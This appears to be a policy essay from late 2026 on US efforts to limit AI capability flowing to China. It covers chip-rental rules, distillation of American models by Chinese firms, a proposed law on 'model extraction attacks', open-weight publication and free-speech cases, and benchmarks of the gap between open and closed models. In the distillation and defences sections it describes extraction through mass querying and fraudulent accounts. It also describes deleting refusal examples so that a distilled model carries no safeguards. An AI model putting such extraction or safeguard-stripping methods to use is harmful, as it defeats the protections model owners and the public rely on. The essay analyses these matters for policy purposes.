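A Chinese developer that cannot get an American model can build a rival on American chips, which for years it could rent from data centres abroad. The Bureau's rule of 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that will supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

The rule is meant to hinder companies from countries of concern that want to "train advanced SI models", according to its text as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote it, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote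 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

If each of the 760 chips did 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a large training run, they would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's cutoff for the most powerful models. So the threshold rules out a frontier training run at a single unlicensed data centre. But DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips of similar speed, which 760 chips could do in five months, and fine-tuning takes far less computation.

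The same limit applies to hosting, which means running a finished model for customers. If one copy of a large model needs 16 chips, 760 chips can run 47 copies. That would be enough for a business service with a modest number of clients, but a chatbot with tens of millions of users would need many times more.

Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to dodge. The Bureau counts linked data centres as one. An operator that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. Operators already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos.

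The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the Bureau of Industry and Security has narrowed but not abandoned its old position on remote computing. A data centre in Virginia that bought its chips from an American supplier has exported nothing, so the rule does not appear to apply to it. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, would let the Bureau directly control rentals of computing power like this.

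The rule also doesn't cover China's own chips. It counts computing power regardless of how customers use it, so a Chinese developer that stays under the threshold can use its allowance to train on an American model's answers, which is the most efficient use of scarce chips.

### How one model learns from another's answers

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing software. It sends a large number of programming problems to a stronger model and saves the answers. It runs the code, throws out whatever fails, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. At each point in a saved answer the student model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the teacher's actual token more probable. In symbols, it minimises

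L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token in position t of the teacher's answer. If the student gave the right token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the total (using natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.2.

A laboratory that owns both models can train the student better than an outsider can, because it sees all the teacher's probabilities, while an outsider usually sees only the answer. For the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 95% and Sydney 4%, and from these figures the student can also learn that Sydney is the most likely mistake.

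Outsiders can also use the teacher as a judge. The student generates several answers, the teacher ranks them, and the developer rewards the student for the highest-ranked ones. According to Mahmood, OpenAI told the House select committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers now use its models to filter training data and replace human graders. This saves a great deal of human labour.

How much of the teacher's ability a student model learns depends on the task. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests found that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that a better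 base model would help more than further imitation.

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 in 2025 were more encouraging for imitators. It fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's written-out reasoning, and the student solved 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. A Qwen base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead solved 47%. Mathematics suits distillation because the teacher can write down every step. A few hundred thousand answers can't contain a broad store of facts, so the student must learn those facts in its own pretraining.

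Distillation may not transfer any of a model's safeguards. A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training examples include refusals, and a developer can delete those. *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the White House listed this among its concerns in April 2026. Distillation can also transfer faults unintentionally, as happened with R1's biases when DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers.

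### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published accounts of distillation in February 2026. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI said it had also seen suspicious activity from other large Chinese developers, some university laboratories and Russia.

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot, and only about 150,000, or 1%, to DeepSeek, the company that American politicians criticize most.

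If each of the 16 million exchanges had a 1,000-token answer, the answers would total 16 billion tokens, about a tenth of one per cent of the nearly 15 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. The number of exchanges is also twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its Qwen experiment. The campaigns were therefore much too small to replace pretraining, but easily large enough to change how a finished model reasons or writes code.

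According to TechRadar, the State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their joint advisory. They went further than the laboratories had, calling distillation the core of the six Chinese companies' development strategy and judging that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They reported that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's programming and customer service, that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, that StepFun used Claude and GPT models for Step 4, and that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of getting the distilled data.

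Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train V3 and R1. Those three models came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. They could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing anyone to build on it.

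Moonshot could have used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as has been claimed, but almost certainly only in the last stage of training. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June 2026 and did not begin to return until July, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3.

None of this refutes the central accusation, which agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported from their own records. But it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of any particular model. Most of the agencies' evidence is also not public.

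China's embassy in Washington had denied the earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", as TechRadar reports. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They said that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. That would also explain why V3's output sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, which Mahmood treats as a sign of large-scale distillation, but not the accounts that OpenAI says DeepSeek's employees used.

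### How much distillation explains

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, provides the best evidence that does not come from American companies or officials. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. Since the organisations wrote these documents themselves, it is hard to argue that Americans made the practice up. But the number of documents does not show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

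Mahmood tries to infer this from timing. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and he thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap. Distillation would produce one, because developers can't distill a model until they have access to it. But other factors would too. Chinese developers read the same published research, hire people who have worked at American laboratories, and can see from each American release what is worth attempting. A lasting chip shortage could also hold them back by a fairly constant amount. Mahmood concedes that distillation's contribution is hard to estimate.

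Soon after Anthropic released its figures, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, said he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have mattered much. He took the millions of exchanges from Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. His view seems right, and it makes the agencies' word "core" look too strong for at least one of the six companies. But Anthropic could count only the accounts it had caught on its own service.

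The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocking by OpenAI and Anthropic is delaying Z.AI's GLM-5.5. This may be a natural experiment on the effect of blocking, but the new chip rule arrived at about the same time, which makes that effect hard to measure.

The exact share may matter less for policy than the kind of ability involved. Writing code and working as an agent, which the agencies say are among the skills Chinese companies extracted, also make a model useful for cyberattacks. A developer that does its own pretraining but extracts these skills from another model still gains the abilities American officials most want to protect.

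### Defences and their cost to honest users

The security agencies recommend that American developers detect suspicious use, alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with each other and with cloud companies. Developers also hide or summarise a model's step-by-step reasoning, because it is the most valuable material for training a copy, and some watermark their models' answers to help them recognise a copy later.

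Developers detect distillation by looking for accounts that behave like a data-collection programme rather than a person or an ordinary business. Many honest customers also behave this way. CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek's code took tens of thousands of systematically varied prompts, and query tests of a model's ancestry take thousands. To the developer, a safety test can look much like a distillation campaign, so an automatic block may stop people checking whether the model is safe.

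Even a good filter would wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 24,000 of them are fraudulent, the number Anthropic reported. A filter that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones.

How those customers are affected depends on how the developer responds. If it asks them for more identification, they lose some time. If it suspends them, a small business may lose a tool it needs that day. The agencies' proposal to alter answers subtly is the most troubling, because a customer who gets slightly worse code without being told cannot complain or switch to another model. Altering answers would make sense only where the evidence is very strong, and a developer with such evidence could usually just close the account. The argument for doing it anyway is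 that a distiller that doesn't know it has been caught will waste money on bad data.

Hiding a model's reasoning leaves users such as doctors and accountants with less to check its conclusions against, and outside researchers lose a way to find out why it misbehaved. Sharing information among companies would help against campaigns that use several services at once. But firms that compete for the same customers would be exchanging data about them, so there need to be limits on what they share.

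### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

A developer's main legal protection against distillation is its terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models on its models' answers. Suing a company in Hangzhou for breach of contract would probably achieve little. On 15 April 2026 two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced a bill that would let the government punish distillation.

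U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The extraction must also meet one of these conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
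- it breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs

Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, their focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Training that complies with the owner's terms is not an attack. The bill protects only models with American owners.

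Because meeting one condition is enough, a company could commit an attack without lying to anybody. For example, a French start-up that identified itself openly but trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms would have committed one. It would be an "entity of concern" because the definition includes any foreign person who carries out an attack, wherever that person is. It wouldn't matter that France is not a country of concern under the bill, which names China and Russia and lets the Secretary of State add others from Country Group D:5. An American start-up that did the same thing would face at most a lawsuit from Anthropic.

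*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA, sets out the main objections. Terms of service are a weak basis for government sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This definition would still cover everything Anthropic described in February, but would leave the French start-up's case to the courts.

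The Secretary of State would have 180 days to determine who had carried out attacks or sold access to barred users. The department would publish a list of the attackers. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for each name, because the government would rely heavily on what AI companies told it about their competitors. The bill doesn't require one, and it forbids officials to publish the companies' confidential information without permission. It protects services that help people in countries of concern reach the internet for free expression, as long as those services do nothing else to provide banned accounts.

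Attackers could face two kinds of punishment. The president could block an attacker's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal in it, with exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid. Anyone who deliberately broke such an order could go to prison for up to 20 years under the existing emergency-powers statute. A committee of officials would also have to vote on whether to add attackers, and companies at least half-owned by them, to the Entity List.

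As introduced, the bill requires the committee to vote on Entity List additions within 210 days of enactment, but only for attackers whom officials identify after the initial 180-day assessment. The required vote oddly excludes the companies named in that assessment, which would presumably include most of those in the September advisory. Commerce could still list them under its ordinary powers, and Z.AI has been on the list since 2025.

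Blocking would be the more serious threat for companies that sell abroad. If the president blocked Moonshot, an American firm that needed a commercial licence for Kimi probably couldn't pay for one. The law is meant to stop China from getting American capabilities, but it would then also keep a Chinese model out of American products.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The vote was on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. Huizenga also proposed adding the text to a larger measure, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The bill was evidently still not law in mid-November,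 when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

A milder bill followed in October. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that members of both parties want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on countering distillation. The guidance would not punish Chinese companies for distilling American models, but it could help smaller American developers without a security team as large as Anthropic's, and they could use it without proving who was behind an account.

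## Open weights and open research

A developer that keeps its model weights private can serve customers in France and refuse those in Iran. Once it publishes the weights, people in both countries can download them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Licence terms do little to change this. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withholds rights in its multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. That is enough to stop a careful German firm, but a foreign intelligence service would ignore such a clause.

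Publication cannot be limited to allies, so a transfer rule has to either exempt it or forbid it. An exemption lets a developer give the whole world a model that it could not lawfully sell to one Chinese customer. If publication is forbidden, a hospital in Ohio and a university in Toronto also lose the chance to run the model on their own machines.

### The exemptions in American export law

American export controls do not cover most published technology or software. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), technology or software is *published* once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The military-intelligence rule that Commerce invoked against Anthropic covers only items subject to the regulations, so Commerce could not use it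 to stop people sharing an open-weight model.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the exemption also covers a draft that a researcher intends to publish and sends to foreign co-authors, a journal's editors or people doing fundamental research. It does not cover weights that a company shares with chosen testers and has no plan to publish.

A second exemption covers *fundamental research*, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results are free of export controls if the researchers intend to publish them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that this holds even if no journal accepts the paper. LBNL's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance for staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, warns that a project loses the exemption if the researchers let a sponsor or the government approve their publications, or accept limits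 on the team's citizenship. A sponsor that insists on excluding Chinese citizens can thus bring the whole project under export controls.

The policy behind this exemption dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and in 1982 the Defense Department had about a hundred papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel then concluded that openness did the country more good than secrecy. President Reagan adopted that view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of September 1985. The directive leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If security requires control of federally funded work, the government is supposed to classify it rather than leave it in an uncertain middle category.

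NSDD-189 suits a university laboratory better than a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which keeps many of its training methods private for commercial reasons. The exemption also covers only research results. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that it does not apply to controlled technology released to researchers for use in their work. If a company lent a university its private weights, the university could publish its findings but could not treat the weights as exempt.

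The Bureau has excluded some published encryption software from the publication exemption, along with files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The gun exception is the closer precedent for weights, because a computer also runs weights directly, without anyone having to understand them first.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security put model weights on the control list in January 2025, it left out open weights. It expected open models to do more good than harm, and it gave up little control by excluding them. No known open-weight model had then been trained with more than the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). The Bureau also wrote in its security guidelines for data centres that nothing in them should prevent the "intentional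 publication of model weights, data, or code" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

A developer with a model above the threshold would therefore have needed a licence to send the weights to a Swiss bank, but not to publish them openly.

The weight control has since been rescinded, but *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that the underlying legal authority remains intact. The Bureau could therefore write a new control. One that covered published weights would require another exception to the publication exemption and would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge.

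### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein was a mathematics student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it, and he sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It held that the licence requirement was a *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it happens, and that it gave officials too much freedom to refuse.

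Bernstein's victory has less legal weight than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. According to Lawfare, the government let Bernstein post his work before those judges could rule. Other courts have still cited the withdrawn opinion widely.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. It left open whether the export controls were lawful and sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the government's security interest, because code also makes computers do things.

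In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it. The order targeted the program's function rather than any idea it expressed.

### Are weights speech?

Bernstein wrote Snuffle himself, and another cryptographer could learn his method by reading it. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets a model's billions of weights, and someone who read them would learn almost nothing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes for this reason that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which people do not discuss number by number. Lawfare's article also finds no general right to distribute weights.

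The fact that people can't read model weights doesn't by itself settle whether the First Amendment protects them. A digital photograph is also a file of numbers that nobody reads, and it is protected because a viewer can turn the numbers back into a picture. But a photographer chooses the picture, while no one at Meta composes Llama's answers, so the comparison depends partly on whether a model's answers are speech. One of the first judges to consider that question was not persuaded that they are. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) attacks that conclusion as contrary to law and logic. Even if no one is speaking, people who read the answers may have a right to receive them.

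The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. This argument is most convincing for researchers who publish a model so that others can examine how it represents grammar or deception, because they are communicating a result and a written description would be a poor substitute. It is less convincing for a company that publishes weights to win cloud customers. Courts might protect some releases and not others, which would make a general ban on publication risky for the government but would not give every developer a right to publish.

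Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, urges supporters of free access to go beyond the argument that "code is speech" and look for facts that would make a strong test case, including a plaintiff from outside the AI labs. thezvi quotes his remarks in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

If the Commerce Department required a licence to publish the weights of very capable American models, the legal test would depend on whether weights are speech. If they are not, the department would need little more than a sensible reason for the requirement. If they are, it would argue, as in *Corley*, that it was regulating what the model can do, such as breaking into networks. It would then have to show that the requirement served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. That would be hard if an equally capable Chinese model were already available to download,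 because the requirement would restrict the American developer's speech without keeping the capability from a hostile state. The legal case for the requirement is therefore strongest for a model well ahead of every open one.

If Congress forbade Americans to use Chinese weights, an American who downloads Qwen could claim a First Amendment right to receive it, though Alibaba could not claim such rights for what it publishes in Hangzhou. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist literature only to Americans who asked for it. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law ordering TikTok's sale, mainly because of the data the app collected, but a local copy of Qwen sends no data to China. Congress would do better to justify a ban by hidden faults in the weights than by their political slant, because courts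 almost never allow restrictions based on viewpoint.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot, said it was "ultimately impossible" to ban models whose weights are freely available online. A government can still refuse to run Chinese models itself without stopping anyone else from reading or publishing anything.

### Whether to restrict the most capable models

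The case for restricting open weights is that every other safeguard depends on keeping the weights private. Once they are public, rival states can use them as well as anyone. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama 2, although Meta's terms forbade military use. ChatBIT is weak evidence of harm because it used a small model that was already out of date, but nothing would have stopped its makers from using a better one.

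If a new model can find serious flaws in common software, its developer can give it to the companies that maintain that software before releasing it more widely. Publishing the weights instead gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day. Defenders usually have more work to do, because a hospital, for example, has to install every patch to keep out an attacker who needs only one flaw.

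In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, published a report on open-weight models that President Biden had ordered. The agency assessed how much danger open weights add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions but did not rule them out. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks and on the gap between open and closed models, compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

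That was a sensible answer for 2024, but the government has carried out only part of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading Chinese open-weight models after their release, but no one has published the thresholds, so nobody outside government can tell which result would lead to a restriction. The voluntary review of unreleased models, set up in 2026, apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. This seems backwards, because early review is worth more for open-weight models. A developer can withdraw a dangerous closed model but not weights it has already published. The review could not compel Chinese laboratories to take part, but it could cover American ones such as Meta and Reflection AI without forbidding them to publish.

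The exclusion followed a campaign by Nvidia and others in favour of open models. Their main statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July that more than 200 companies and organisations eventually signed. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, but not Anthropic. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* noted Anthropic's absence, and also that of Amazon, which signed later. Many signatories have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models, and DoorDash has used Chinese models.

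The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The argument about defenders is strong for a small security firm or a foreign hospital that no laboratory would choose as a trusted partner, but weaker for the large software companies that already get early access.

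Supporters of open weights compare them with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison holds for inspection, since researchers have found faults in DeepSeek's models by running the weights themselves. It does not hold for repair. Users install fixes to open-source software because they want their computers to be safe, but a criminal who has a dangerous model has no reason to install a safer version.

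The signatories oppose "premature" restrictions, and few of their opponents want to ban every open model. The two sides disagree about how capable a model must be before publishing it becomes too dangerous, which is the threshold NTIA asked for.

### Who supplies open weights now

Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of the American share of just under 16%. According to Luong, Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face by March 2026, and other developers had built more than 100,000 models there from it.

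Usage has shifted toward Chinese open-weight models faster than downloads have. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, Lawfare reports. The three most popular models there in October were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. On a similar service run by the American company Vercel, open-weight models handled a record 62% of tokens on 22 August and 54% on 25 August, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Vercel figures include open models from every country, though the newspaper credits Chinese ones with most of the growth.

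These numbers cover users of OpenRouter and Vercel, who are comparing models and often want the cheapest that will do the job. They exclude, for instance, a bank with a direct contract with OpenAI. They also count tokens rather than spending, and people use more of whatever is cheap. The figures are good evidence that Chinese companies dominate open weights among independent developers, but they don't show that most American businesses depend on Chinese AI.

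American companies also publish model weights. Reuters lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, and the start-up Thinking Machines' Inkling. The House committees found no American open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) on 27 August 2026, and a subcommittee approved it five days later. A draft had circulated at a House hearing in June, where Chilson (2026) cited it in his testimony. According to *Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from Evans's office, the bill would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from using American open models, work with companies to remove those obstacles, and publish comparisons with models from adversary countries on cost, performance and adoption. The department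 would also assess the adversary models for censorship, weak safeguards and threats to Americans' data.

Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards because the risk assessments cover only foreign models. The complaint has some merit, even though the newspaper speaks for a government that censors its own models. Buyers would learn more if Commerce ran the same tests on American open models and published both sets of results.

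The bill supports models that Americans develop and make available, and excludes those from covered nations or companies they control. If a start-up in Denver fine-tuned Qwen, a Chinese base model, and published the result, that definition would not clearly exclude it. Commerce would need to test which base model each model was built from, to keep the programme from promoting the models it is meant to replace.

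The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked President Trump on 20 November to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products. Reuters also reported that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia had already committed a combined 152 million dollars to the Allen Institute for AI for fully open research models. Luong cites an estimate that four large American technology companies made at least 350 billion dollars in capital investments that year, more than 2,000 times as much.

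### Would restriction hand the field to China?

The July letter warns that restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". Recent history doesn't quite support the usual version of this argument, since Chinese models took the lead even though the United States has never restricted the publication of weights.

Lack of computing power doesn't explain it either, since China's large cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025, about a ninth of what the four American companies did. The American companies mostly chose to keep their best models private and charge for them, while Chinese developers published theirs and charged little. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on an index of ability, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 $4.81.

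A new restriction could still make matters worse, depending on its breadth. If Commerce banned the release of any American model as good as today's leading Chinese ones, it would remove their only likely competitors, and developers who wanted good open weights would have to use Chinese models. A ban limited to models far ahead of every open model would still allow those competitors, but it would deny American developers the chance to lead. Investors might also hesitate to fund a company whose whole plan was to publish the best model it could build.

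*Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) has the right question for its title. Suppose an American laboratory could publish a model in January, and a Chinese laboratory will publish an equally capable one in June. Withholding the American model keeps its capabilities from attackers and foreign armies for up to five months. If the Chinese model had instead come out the previous November, withholding would delay only the people who would rather use an American one. Publishing may also bring the June date forward, since Chinese developers could study the American weights. Restriction is therefore most useful when American developers are far ahead, and at present their owners already choose to keep the most capable American models closed.

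### Students, staff and joint papers

People also carry knowledge between countries, and American AI research relies heavily on people from abroad. A 2022 survey found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. In recent years students on temporary visas have earned more than half of American doctorates in computer science. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours immigration, found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of the 43 leading American AI companies it examined.

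The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. A policy that made all such researchers leave would transfer far more know-how to China than a few thieves could.

Joint research between American and Chinese institutions is a smaller issue. *Wired* counted 141 papers with authors at both among the 5,290 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, or just under 3%. Ending such projects would not keep their results from China, since the papers are public, but it would stop the researchers from learning from each other as they work.

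Under present rules, a professor in Michigan can write a paper with a colleague at Tsinghua University in Beijing and exchange drafts, provided they intend to publish and use no controlled material. Senator Hawley's decoupling bill of January 2025 would forbid the collaboration even if they published every result.

The bill might also affect her teaching, because its definition of "export" covers deemed exports. If she explained an unfinished training method to a Chinese doctoral student in her laboratory, a prosecutor could argue that she had exported AI technology to China. Her lawyer would point to the exemption for fundamental research, but that exemption is in the Commerce Department's regulations, and a court would have to decide whether it also limits a separate law. Until a court decided, the safest course for her university would be to admit fewer Chinese students.

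## What denial gains in time and costs in trade

An American laboratory can keep its newest model from China, but a Chinese laboratory usually publishes one of similar ability within months. The argument for transfer rules is therefore mostly about time, and it depends on four premises:

1. The American model would add to a rival's dangerous abilities.
2. The rival has no equal model of its own.
3. The control keeps the model away from the rival.
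4. Somebody puts the time gained to use.

If any of the four is false, denial achieves little. Even if all four are true, the lost sales and damaged alliances may outweigh the time gained.

### What an American model would add

The first premise is weakest for military planning. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese AI threatens American security. It also found that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). High energy use and slow responses have kept these models from wide deployment, and access to an American model would not obviously solve either problem. The report also notes that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6%. A rival therefore already has some of this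 ability, though making a virus takes much more than answering questions about viruses.

The premise is much stronger for hacking. In July 2026 NIST published results from ExploitBench, which scores how powerful an attack a model can build against a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41%. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, scored 21%. Access to Mythos Preview would have given a Chinese hacker a capability that no published Chinese model could provide.

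Some security researchers doubt that the difference matters much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI agents beat Mythos in several tests, though it sells a competing product. These objections apply mainly to attackers who are already skilled. A leading intelligence service employs experts who can write exploits, so a model would mostly let it attack more targets at once, while a small criminal gang would gain skills it never had. Transfer rules mainly target states, which may gain less from a model than gangs do.

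### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measures of the gap convert test scores into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, uses a version limited to hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. NIST matched GLM-5.2 with older American models of similar ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled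 person.

| Source | Comparison | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by task length | 4.4 months |
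| NIST | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

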